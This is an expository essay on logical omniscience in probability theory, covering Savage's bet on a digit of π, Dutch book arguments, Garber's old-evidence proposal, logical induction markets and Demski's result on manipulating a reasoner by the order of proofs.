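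The encyclopedia adds that the standard theories of how evidence supports hypotheses use probability and give every truth of logic and mathematics a probability of 1. On these theories, no observation could make us more or less confident of the distributive law. A follower of Quine can say that probability theory is as open to revision as anything else, but would then need another account of how evidence works. Quine did not have one, and when a critic raised the matter in the 1980s, he admitted knowing little about it beyond common knowledge.

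## Why standard probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty

Standard probability theory makes no allowance for doubts about logic. If classical logic is correct, the theory implies that it is irrational to wonder whether Putnam was right to reject the distributive law. The same goes for being unsure of a distant digit of π. Both results follow from the axioms in a few lines.

### From the axioms to omniscience

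Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the axioms in a standard form. Writing $P(A)$ for the probability of A, they are:

1. Every logical truth has probability 1.
2. No statement has a probability below 0.
3. If logic rules out A and B both being true, then $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$.

Probabilism is the view that your credences are rational only if they obey these axioms. Bayesians accept probabilism and add a rule for learning. When you learn E, your new credence in A should be your old $P(A \text{ and } E)$ divided by your old $P(E)$.

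The first axiom already demands certainty of every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. The axioms also say something about consequences. Since "B or not B" is a logical truth, B and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, and since neither is negative, neither is above 1. Now suppose that A entails B. Then A and "not B" cannot both be true, so the third axiom gives

$$P(A \text{ or not } B) = P(A) + P(\text{not } B) = P(A) + 1 - P(B).$$

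The left-hand side is at most 1, so $P(A) \le P(B)$. Probability theory therefore requires you to be at least as confident in a consequence as in the statement it follows from, however hard it is to see that it follows.

Fermat's last theorem says that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is a whole number above 2. It follows from the usual axioms of mathematics, so according to probabilism, anyone certain of those axioms should have been certain of the theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Dogramaci points out that some doubt seemed reasonable even afterwards, because the first proof Wiles presented in public contained an error.

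Statements that entail each other must have the same probability. Mathematicians have an old joke that the axiom of choice is obviously true, the well-ordering theorem is obviously false, and nobody can tell about Zorn's lemma. Given the other axioms of set theory, all three are equivalent, so probabilism rules out giving them the different probabilities these reactions suggest.

A claim about a digit of π, though not itself a logical truth, can be proved or disproved from a few axioms of arithmetic by a routine calculation. If you are certain of those axioms, probability theory therefore requires your credence that the $10^{100}$th digit is a 7 to be 1 or 0. But it allows any credence in the continuum hypothesis, which no calculation could settle because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

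Standard probability theory also can't describe someone who becomes certain of a theorem by reading a proof. The theory requires their credence in the theorem to be 1 before they read the proof, and updating on new evidence never changes a credence of 1.

### Savage's bet on a digit of π

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to establish the modern theory, complained that full compliance with it would absurdly require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the bet was worth. The theory can't be used to weigh that cost against the prize, because computing the digit is only worth something to a person who doesn't know it, and the theory doesn't allow for such a person. Savage wanted a theory that took the effort of thinking into account, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

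One of the main reasons for accepting probabilism is the Dutch book argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that if you have a credence of 0.6 in something, you should be willing to pay any price below 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. He will pay 59 cents each for a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain. Exactly one will pay a dollar, so he loses 18 cents whatever the weather.

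Now suppose that a woman has a credence of 0.1 that a certain distant digit of π is a 7 and 0.9 that it is not, when in fact it is. She will pay 89 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is not a 7, and she will lose the 89 cents. She does not win in any situation consistent with the axioms of arithmetic, so by the same argument she seems irrational too.

But her loss is sure in a different sense. The man could add up two prices and see that he will lose, and a bookie could exploit him without knowing anything about the weather. The woman's credences in the ten possible digits are 0.1 each and correctly add up to 1. A bookie who hasn't computed the digit doesn't know which side of the bet to take. One who has computed it has the same sort of advantage as a bookie who already knows the result of a race, and losing money to such a person is unlucky rather than irrational.

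A defender of probabilism will point out that the horse could have lost the race, whereas the digit could not have been different, but it is hard to see why this should matter to a person who knows neither result. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, illustrates this with the American activist Stokely Carmichael, who later took the name Kwame Ture. Someone who has not heard about the change of name might bet that Carmichael was a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and that Ture was not. Because they are the same man, this bet does not win in any possible situation, but making it need not be irrational.

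A second argument for probabilism is about accuracy. If we penalise a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, the woman's credence of 0.1 in "the digit is a 7" gets a penalty of 0.81, while a credence of 1 would get no penalty in any logically possible situation. Dogramaci replies that an attitude can be accurate without being rational. Someone who believed Fermat's last theorem in 1980 for no reason had an accurate belief. The woman's credence could clearly be more accurate, but that doesn't settle whether she did anything wrong in having it.

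### Situations a person has not ruled out

The betting argument is meant to show that credences are irrational if they lose money in every possible situation, so what it proves depends on which situations we count. As a repair, Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that we count every situation the person does not know to be impossible, and he called such situations personally possible. The woman has not ruled out that the digit is a 3, and her ticket would pay if it were, so she does not face a sure loss in this sense. The man still does, assuming he knows that it can't both rain and not rain.

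On this view, learning a proof is like learning that it is raining, because both rule out some situations you had considered possible. Pettigrew describes a student who has just learned to use truth tables and wants to know whether "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p" is a logical truth. The table has four rows, and the formula is a logical truth if it comes out true in all of them. Standard probability theory requires the student to be certain of the formula before she fills in any row.

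We can put numbers on what actually happens. There are 16 ways in which the four rows could come out. Suppose that the student's initial credence that all four come out true is 1/2, and that she spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 patterns, giving each 1/30. When the first row comes out true, 7 of those 15 patterns remain. Her credence becomes

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 7/30} = \frac{15}{22},$$

or about 0.68. After the second row it is 0.83, after the third 0.94, and after the fourth it is 1. She has followed the ordinary Bayesian rule at every step, even though 15 of the 16 patterns she began with were logically impossible.

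Pettigrew argues that the betting and accuracy arguments, properly understood, support only a weaker norm than probabilism. Your credences must be a weighted average of the truth values, counting true as 1 and false as 0, that sentences have in the situations that are personally possible for you. Take three sentences A, B and C, where C is "A or B" in an unfamiliar notation. Before you notice this, all eight combinations of true and false are possible for you, so any credences between 0 and 1 are allowed, even a lower one in C than in A. Once you see what C means, your credence in it must be at least as high as your credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If you then learn that A and B can't both be true, it must equal their sum. The ordinary axioms start to apply one at a time, as you learn the logical facts behind them.

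Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that this is too lenient, because Hacking sets no limit on what a person may fail to notice. Suppose you are certain that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, but you have never put the two together. On Hacking's view, you may then have any credence that the match is off. Hacking thought that a bookie who knew no more than you did could still exploit you. (MacFie similarly considers arbitrage between traders with limited computing power.) But as Ellery Eells pointed out in 1985, if you are unaware that your credences are incoherent, so is a bookie who is only as well informed as you are. You therefore still count as rational until you notice the incoherence.

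Pettigrew's answer relies on a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, which Hacking had also mentioned. Getting free information before you make a decision never lowers your expected gain, and raises it if the information might change your choice. This applies to logical information too, except that thinking takes time and effort. Suppose somebody offers you $10 for naming a distant digit of π. If you guess, you will win $1 on average. If you compute the digit first, you will win $10. So you should compute it if you value the time and effort at less than $9, and guess otherwise.

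This is more or less what Savage wanted. It explains why we criticise people for missing easy consequences but not hard ones, and why a logic lecturer has less excuse than a first-year student for doubting a standard law. However, to apply the rule you need some idea of how much effort the thinking will take and what it is likely to turn up. A mathematician starting work on a conjecture may know neither, and working them out also takes effort. If she had to justify that effort in the same way, she would never begin.

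### What a person is in a position to know

Dogramaci has a different objection to approaches of this kind, aimed at a theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams. Williams wanted to allow for people who are unsure which logic is correct, for example because they think liar sentences may be exceptions to "A or not A". His theory makes what is possible for you depend on what you think *might* be true, and Dogramaci fears that nobody could ever break its rules. If a man gives credence 1/2 to rain, 1/2 to snow and 3/4 to "rain or snow", we can always say that he must think it might both rain and snow.

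Pettigrew replies that ruling out a situation and setting a credence are separate processes, and that one can fail without the other. Someone who has proved a formula many times, and so has ruled out its being false, may still have a credence of 0.5 in it because of a mental malfunction. That person is breaking the rule. This seems right, though in practice it may be hard to tell such a malfunction from genuine doubt.

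Dogramaci prefers to tie the rules to knowledge, as Hacking did, but makes two changes. First, the rules depend on what you are in a position to know, so you can't escape a requirement by refusing to believe something obvious. Second, they cover only statements you are considering or ought to be considering. The second change comes from Gilbert Harman, who observed that it is a bad idea to fill your mind with trivial consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is made of cheese".

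The resulting rules tell you how to revise your credences as well as what they should look like at a given moment. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed the murder, but has a credence of 0.7 that it was the butler and 0.5 that it was the maid. The detective must use that knowledge to revise the credences until they add up to 1. Under these rules, you don't have to be certain of Fermat's last theorem without a proof, because without one you aren't in a position to know it.

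These rules fit ordinary judgments well, but they give up the short list of axioms that made probability theory attractive. They also rely on the idea of being in a position to know something, which Dogramaci leaves undefined. We need a more precise definition to say exactly when a half-finished calculation should start to count.

### Old evidence and smaller languages

Daniel Garber approached the problem through the history of science. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades before Einstein explained it in 1915, and physicists took the explanation as strong support for general relativity. But if the evidence E is already certain, then $P(E) = 1$, and E cannot raise the probability of the hypothesis H. Einstein seems to have learned instead that H *entails* E, which under standard probability theory he should have known all along.

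Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, which appeared in 1983, proposed treating "H entails E" as a simple sentence with no internal structure, so that it can have a credence between 0 and 1. Suppose that a physicist is certain of E and has the following credences:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| H is false | 0.25 | 0.55 |

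Her credence in H is 0.2. When she finds the derivation, only the left-hand column remains, and her credence in H rises to 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38. Merely ruling out that H is true and E is false would not have changed her credence in H, since she was already certain of E and gave that combination no credence.

The increase depends on the numbers we chose, and other numbers would have made the derivation count against the theory. Garber's approach also removes only some of the omniscience, because the physicist must still be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not" in her language. Eells noted that some of these truths are extremely complicated. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence, but that standard Bayesian methods can.

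In 2004, Haim Gaifman went further by requiring coherence only over a limited set of sentences. Suppose the set contains "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on up to 9, plus the statement that exactly one of these is true. You can coherently give each digit a credence of 0.1, because nothing in the set shows which digit it is. If you add every line of the calculation to the set and are certain of the starting points, coherence requires you to be certain of the right digit.

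This gives a clear sense in which a credence of 0.1 can be faultless. But whether your credences are coherent now depends on the choice of sentences, and something has to determine which sentences belong in the set. Skipper and Bjerring object more generally that a small language is the wrong explanation of our ignorance. People who can't work out a digit of π usually understand all the sentences in the calculation but don't have time to complete it.

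### Reasoning in a limited number of steps

Requiring people to make only the easy inferences doesn't excuse them from the difficult ones, because every difficult inference in first-order logic is a chain of easy ones. If your credences must respect every easy step, they must respect every step of a long proof, including the last. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that no rule about which credences to have at a single moment can require a little logical ability without requiring logical omniscience.

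They suggest describing how credences can *change* when someone reasons. Each reasoner can carry out some number $n$ of inference steps. If B follows from A in at most $n$ steps, a reasoner whose credence in A is 0.7 can reason their way to a credence of at least 0.7 in B. The proof that 91 has a prime factor below 10 used modus ponens twice. Someone certain of its axioms can become certain in one step that 91 is not prime, but needs two steps to become certain that 91 has a prime factor below 10.

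The long chain is no longer a problem, because being able to take any one step does not mean being able to take all of them. But situations in this theory can break any rule of logic, so "A and B" may be false in a situation where A is true and B is true. The usual formula for learning, which divides by $P(E)$, therefore no longer makes sense as it stands. Skipper and Bjerring replace it with one that directly uses the situations where each of the two sentences is true.

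A more serious limitation is that the theory covers which inferences you can make, but not which you should make. Franz Berto and Mark Jago raised this objection, and Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory shouldn't prescribe inferences any more than it should prescribe which evidence to collect. The number of steps in a proof is also a rough measure of difficulty. Anyone can follow a good 20-step proof, but finding it may take years. The theory still treats the theorem as within reach of everyone who can manage 20 steps.

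### Measuring incoherence

We could also keep the standard rather than weaken it, and admit that people who are unsure about mathematics fall short of it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane return to a proposal of this kind in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), having also discussed it in a 2012 paper on Savage's problem. They start with de Finetti's game, in which you name a price for an unknown quantity and must then buy or sell at that price, whichever your opponent chooses. Suppose the quantity is a distant digit of π, in dollars. If you think all ten digits are equally likely, you will name $4.50, the average of the numbers from 0 to 9. If the digit is a 7, your opponent can buy at $4.50 and make $2.50. The only coherent price for a mathematical constant is its actual value, so uncertainty about it cannot be expressed as ordinary personal probability.

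One way round this is to drop the requirement that a person with credences in some statements must also have credences in all their logical combinations, as Gaifman did. Another is Good's device of an assistant, the "statistician's stooge", who hides from you which number the question is about. You can then coherently give probability 1/10 to each possible value of the unnamed digit. But if you know that it is a digit of π, pretending not to know breaks the rule that you should use all your evidence.

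They suggest measuring *how* incoherent a person is by dividing the guaranteed loss by a measure of the amount at stake. If we divide by the total face value of the tickets, the man who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain loses up to 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets, a rate of 0.1. The woman who gave 0.1 to the correct digit loses up to 90 cents on one ticket, a rate of 0.9. The usual alternatives to dividing by face value give the same ranking.

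That seems backwards, since the man was muddled and the woman was merely ignorant. Knowing the rate doesn't help her either. She gave each digit a credence of 0.1, so her rate is 0.9 whichever digit is correct, but she can't identify the losing bet without computing the digit. A rate of incoherence may still be useful for comparing mistakes that a person can detect, such as giving the ten digits credences that add up to 2.

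### Omniscience as an ideal

Many Bayesians reply that logical omniscience was meant only as an ideal. David Christensen defends this view with a story about two people, which Dogramaci retells. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Cherry is just as confident about grizzly cubs in general, but has no idea that Kelly is near one, so she isn't confident that Kelly is in danger either. Kelly has made a serious reasoning mistake, whereas Cherry has only missed a fact. Christensen argues that someone who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would be logically omniscient. Declan Smithies adds that the logical facts themselves give everyone a justification for believing them.

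Dogramaci answers that Kelly has to draw the conclusion because she ought to care whether she is in danger. Most logical truths do not interest her, and being permitted to believe something is different from being required to. We could also call a reasoner ideal because we ignore limits of time and memory, as physicists ignore friction, but then the theory is about a reasoner without those limits, and someone who never breaks a rule of rationality could still think slowly.

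Christensen also compares rationality with chess. Nobody plays perfectly, but we understand what perfect play would be and can judge real moves by it. Dogramaci objects that a chess player has to make a move, whereas a thinker need not have an opinion. That objection doesn't apply to Savage's example, where the person has to bet. Pettigrew's theory gives the ideal a more modest role. If thinking took no time or effort, you would have no excuse for not working out all the consequences of your beliefs, but you might still have an excuse for not looking out of the window, because gathering evidence would still take some.

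Even if omniscience is a sensible ideal, it is no guide for someone who can't get near it, and imitating it can make their credences less accurate. An omniscient reasoner would be certain of one digit. If you imitate this by becoming certain of a digit picked at random, you will be wrong nine times out of ten. Your squared penalties for all ten statements about the digit will add up to 1.8 on average, compared with 0.9 if you had given each digit a credence of 0.1.

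The weaker norms do not fully solve this problem either. Suppose that a man who has calculated nothing gives a credence of 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the other digits. His credences add up to 1, and he has overlooked nothing he was in a position to know, so neither Hacking nor Dogramaci can fault him. If the digit is 7, he is even closer to the omniscient reasoner than the woman who gave it 0.1. His error shows up only when he answers many such questions the same way, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues, in their work on logical induction, judge a reasoner by a whole sequence of credences.

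## Logical induction as a model of belief before proof

If a reasoner gives a credence of 0.91 to "this digit is a 7" for every distant digit of π and trades at her credences, anyone can profit by selling her tickets for 91 cents that pay a dollar if the digit is a 7. About one ticket in ten will pay out, so the seller makes an average of 81 cents per ticket. The seller does not need to calculate any digits, only to notice that 7s are less common than the reasoner thinks.

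Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 theory of logical induction requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from a reasoner's credences while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than the traditional Dutch book requirement, and a computer program can meet it.

### A market in unproven sentences

The theory starts with a deductive process, a program that lists theorems over time. Let $D_n$ be the finite set of theorems it has listed by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual first-order axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters therefore appears on day 1,000,000.

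Each day, another program sets a price for every sentence. If $P_n(\varphi) = 0.3$, then on day $n$ anyone can buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if $\varphi$ is true. These prices are the reasoner's credences, and the sequence of prices over all days is the market.

A trader is a betting strategy that turns the prices so far into a list of orders for the day. Traders must be efficient, meaning that the strategy for day $n$ can be computed in time polynomial in $n$. This time limit grows each day, but it is usually far too short to find a proof. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.

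It is harder to say how much a trader has won, because many tickets have not paid out yet and some, such as those on the continuum hypothesis, never will. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in many "worlds". A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and on day $n$ we consider all the worlds that respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make everything in $D_n$ true. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all the worlds still open on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

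> No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one ticket a day risks 50 cents a day until the theorem appears on the list, and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so this market fails. Now suppose a ticket on the continuum hypothesis always costs 20 cents and a ticket on its negation always costs 30. The pair costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar in every world, so a trader can exploit these prices too, even if neither ticket ever pays out.

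The criterion allows some losses. A bookie who has calculated a single digit can win 90 cents from the woman who gave it a credence of 0.1. The criterion rules out only a method of winning unlimited amounts from her.

### Why such a market exists

Although there are infinitely many traders and their orders depend on the prices, a program can set prices like this by working out what the traders would do at each possible price and choosing one at which they can't gain.

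Suppose two traders bet on one sentence. At price $p$, one orders $10(0.3 - p)$ tickets and the other orders $30(0.7 - p)$, where a negative number means a sale. Their combined order is $24 - 40p$, which is zero when $p = 0.6$. At 60 cents the first trader sells three tickets and the second buys three, so their combined profit is zero whether the sentence is true or false. If the combined order is never zero, the traders together want either to buy at every price or to sell at every price. We charge a dollar per ticket in the first case and pay nothing in the second, so they can't make a combined profit.

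With many sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues then use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous movement of the points of a cube within the cube leaves at least one point in place. Here each point is a list of prices, and the movement raises the price of whatever the traders want to buy and lowers the price of whatever they want to sell. A list of prices that does not move gives the traders no profit in any world. The program can't always find this list exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the traders gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so their total gain never exceeds a dollar.

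To deal with infinitely many traders, the program combines them into one large fund:

1. It numbers all the efficient traders and lets trader $k$ join on day $k$, so that only finitely many are active at a time.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget $b$, and scales down the copy's orders whenever it might lose more than $b$ dollars.
3. It multiplies the orders of each copy by $2^{-k-b}$ and adds them all up.

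The copies' losses total at most two dollars, because the sum of $b \times 2^{-k-b}$ over all $k$ and $b$ is 2. So if any trader could make unlimited profits, the fund would too, because it would get a fixed fraction of them. But the program sets its prices so that the fund never gains as much as a dollar. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

This argument depends on traders' orders changing continuously with the price. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, a stable price exists. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, that price tends to 50 cents.

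### Distant digits of π

One might expect the day-$n$ price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" to approach 0.1 as $n$ grows. In fact it approaches the truth, either 0 or 1, because known methods can calculate the $n$th digit in time polynomial in $n$, and an efficient trader could use them. We need digits that are further away. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7", so that day 100 is when we look at the price for the $10^{100}$th digit. (Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow far faster than this.)

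Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite selection of them in which 7s are more or less common. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 0.1.$$

To see why, suppose the price was below 0.09 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a ticket on each of those days, unless it was still waiting for the result of an earlier one. Every ticket would eventually get a result, because a finite calculation settles each digit. About a tenth of the tickets would pay a dollar, so the trader would make at least a cent per ticket on average, and its profits would grow without limit. (The real proof replaces the sharp cut-off at 0.09 with a gradual one.) If the price was too high infinitely often, a similar trader would sell tickets instead.

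By contrast, the price of the *individual* sentence $\varphi_{100}$ must eventually approach 1 if the $10^{100}$th digit is a 7, and 0 if it is not, after the deductive process lists that digit. Until then, the price may stay near 0.1 for an extremely long time. The theory therefore supports both of our reactions to the digit, that it has a definite value and that 0.1 is a sensible credence until that value is listed.

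The result depends on an unproved assumption about π. If someone found a quick way to predict these digits, the assigned probability would have to reflect it, and 0.1 would be a bad credence.

### What the criterion guarantees

Many other results follow from the criterion, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false. For example, the price of each sentence converges to a limit $P_\infty(\varphi)$. If a price kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

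These limiting prices always obey the laws of probability, though the prices on a given day may not. So $P_\infty(\varphi)$ is 1 if the axioms prove $\varphi$ and 0 if they refute it. If the axioms prove that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $P_\infty(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) = P_\infty(\varphi) + P_\infty(\psi)$.

A reasoner could get the limits of 1 and 0 right by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof arrived. The more impressive theorem is about learning patterns *before* proofs arrive. Suppose an efficient program can list the theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, though it may not be able to prove them. Then $P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1$. For example, suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. We can prove it for any particular input by running the program, but that might take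 longer than the age of the universe. For large $n$, the market price of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$" is still near 1 by day $n$, long before that run would finish. The prices of the three separate outputs also eventually add up to about 1, even if nobody can tell which one is right.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to Hardy's dealings with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without rigorous proofs. Once Hardy had checked enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

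Undecidable sentences get intermediate credences. If the axioms neither prove nor refute $\varphi$, then

$$0 < P_\infty(\varphi) < 1.$$

Suppose instead that the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader with one dollar could spend up to 50 cents on a ticket when the price fell below a half, up to 25 cents on another when it fell below a quarter, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, but it would collect an unlimited number of tickets. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a world in which all the tickets pay out, so the trader would exploit the market.

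Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that if we later adopt the continuum hypothesis as an axiom, a reasoner who has not given it a credence of 0 can update on it in the ordinary way.

The theorem implies that if the axioms cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, its limiting credence is below 1, even if the conjecture is true. The credence in each case would still go to 1, because if a particular even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes, the axioms can prove it. The same happens with the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Suppose a rule for calculating a length from $n$ is fixed, however fast the lengths grow. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the market's day $n$ price for "there is no proof of a contradiction of that length or shorter" approaches 1 as $n$ grows. But the limiting credence that there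 is no proof of a contradiction of *any* length is below 1.

This seems a defect to anyone who finds the step from "each" to "all" compelling. Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that would remove it by requiring the probability of "every number has the property" to equal the limit of the probabilities that the first $n$ numbers all have it. But the condition has serious drawbacks. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines probabilities that satisfy it and give 1 to every truth of arithmetic. The sentences with probability 1 are then exactly the truths of arithmetic, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. If the probabilities are instead tied to what is provable, as the paper also considers, a formula can define them, but no program can compute them. A logical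 inductor is subject to the same limits. We can compute its prices on any given day, but they may be incoherent, and we can't compute the coherent prices they converge to.

### Guarantees that may arrive too late

Almost all of these theorems are about what happens in the long run. If you changed every price on day 23 of a logical inductor to 0, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. So we can't use the criterion to judge whether a particular credence on a particular day is reasonable.

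We also can't compute in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could tell us, for each sentence, a day after which its price would always be above 0.99 if it were a theorem, and likewise for 0.999 and so on. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that was too low after the stated day. For a theorem the search would succeed, and for any other sentence some price would eventually be too low, because its limiting price is below 1. No program can decide provability, so no program can give us the waiting times.

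The algorithm is too slow to use, because it sets each day's prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also can't concentrate on a question that somebody cares about. They begin their paper by asking how much more confident we should have become in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, after Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. Their theory doesn't provide a number. For the same reason, we can't use it to calculate how much the proof that VP ≠ VNP should raise anyone's credence in P ≠ NP.

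Logical induction is more useful as an ideal to compare other methods with, and researchers still use it this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses a program that cooperates with another only if it can prove, within a time limit, that the other will cooperate. If time runs out, the program treats a nearly finished proof the same as no proof. A logical inductor would have a credence in the other program's cooperation throughout the search.

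### Misled by true theorems

Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows a serious problem with a seemingly simpler method, which is to start with reasonable credences and update them by the ordinary Bayesian rule whenever a new proof arrives. Someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push the reasoner's credence in an undecided sentence up or down as far as they like, without saying anything false. Demski's main theorem is about a reasoner who updates on the fact that a sentence is provable. The simplest version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, is about one who updates on the theorem itself.

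Suppose that a program computes the reasoner's credences, that they respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and that they give no theorem a credence of 0. The manipulator wants to lower the credence in a sentence A:

1. There must be a theorem B whose probability given A is at most 1/2. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. We could then use the reasoner's credences to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.
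2. Since B is a theorem, so is "if A then B". The manipulator shows the reasoner a proof of it.
3. The proof rules out the possibility that A is true and B is false. This removes at least half of the credence in A and none of the credence in "not A".

For example, suppose A has credence 0.5, split equally between "A and B" and "A and not B". Proving that A implies B rules out "A and not B", which leaves 0.25 for A and 0.5 for "not A", so the credence in A falls to 1/3. Repeating this with new theorems lowers it to 1/5, then 1/9, and so on. The manipulator can raise the credence again by proving suitable consequences of "not A", and can alternate between lowering and raising it forever.

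Demski gives the example that people may come to doubt the axiom of choice when they learn what it implies about cutting up a ball. Their doubt is sensible if they came across the result by accident, but less so if an opponent of the axiom spent years looking for its strangest consequences. Mathematicians might mislead themselves even without an opponent, because they choose which proofs to look for.

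The reasoner's mistake is to ignore how they learned the theorems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a remedy by Sam Eisenstat, in which the reasoner has credences about the order of the announcements as well as their content. We give every sentence a positive chance of being announced next, and repeatedly draw sentences at random, rejecting any that contradict earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears in the resulting sequence. When a proof arrives, the reasoner updates on the fact that the sentence was announced at that point, not only on the sentence itself.

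Suppose A has a chance of 0.001 in each draw. As long as nothing has ruled A out, it could be the next announcement, so the credence in A cannot fall below 0.001. Its negation has a similar minimum, which keeps the credence in A from getting too close to 1. Eisenstat also showed that the credences converge, and that their limits depend only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order.

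This solution is neat, but the minimum may be so low that a manipulator can still badly distort the credences before they settle. The reasoner also has to expect, wrongly, that every sentence will eventually be decided. Logical inductors avoid endless manipulation differently. They do not update on proofs by Bayes' rule, and their prices converge whatever order the deductive process uses.

### Estimates that presume independence

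Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated, and correct the estimate if they find a connection. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make this reasoning precise in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Their basic rule is to estimate the average of a product as the product of the averages, unless there is an argument that the two factors are related.

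Goldbach's conjecture shows how this works. About 500,000 pairs of positive integers sum to 1,000,000. Near a large number $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime, which is one in 13.8 here. If the primality of one number in a pair were independent of the other's, there would be about $500{,}000 / 13.8^2$, or 2,600, ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes.

But they are not independent. Two numbers that add up to an even number are both even or both odd, so if one is an odd prime, the other is odd too and has twice the usual chance of being prime. This doubles the estimate to about 5,200. The true number is 5,402, though the estimate is this close partly by luck, because two smaller corrections nearly cancel out. The estimate keeps growing for larger even numbers, so the primes would have to depart extraordinarily far from it for a large even number to have no such pair. This is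 a much better reason to believe the conjecture than the lack of a known counterexample.

Logical induction bases its credences on the track record of betting strategies, so it needs a long series of questions. A heuristic estimate uses the structure of a single question and can give a number immediately. But new arguments can overturn it, and someone can bias it by presenting only the arguments for one side, much as Demski's manipulator can. Christiano, Neyman and Xu left open whether any general method could accept good heuristic arguments without also accepting bad ones.

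In 2025 Neyman proposed a more specific conjecture, based on the idea that extreme coincidences in mathematics have explanations. Take a random circuit that reversibly scrambles strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and if the outputs behaved like random strings, about $2^n$ of these inputs would give outputs that also end in $n$ zeros. It would be an astonishing coincidence if a circuit had none. Neyman conjectured that whenever this happens, there is a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that no such explanation exists for at least 99% of random circuits. The explanation need not be a proof. If the conjecture is right, then at least in this setting, a reasoner who searches well enough and finds no explanation has some reason to expect that the coincidence does not occur.

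### What the theory takes for granted

A logical inductor needs a fixed set of axioms and rules, and a deductive process that applies them reliably. If the process ever listed a contradiction, no worlds would remain in which to value a trader's holdings, so no trader would count as exploiting the market and any prices would satisfy the criterion. The theory does not determine which axioms to adopt. Given the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the market learns what follows from them, and it would do the same for any other consistent axioms that a program can list.

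The theory needs no account of why the theorems are true. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that their algorithm receives only messages such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and that the sentences could just as well describe the pixels in a webcam image. The same list of theorems leads to the same prices whether one takes the deductive process to report independent facts, as a realist can, or to work out the consequences of our rules, as a conventionalist can.

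## How certain a checked proof should make us

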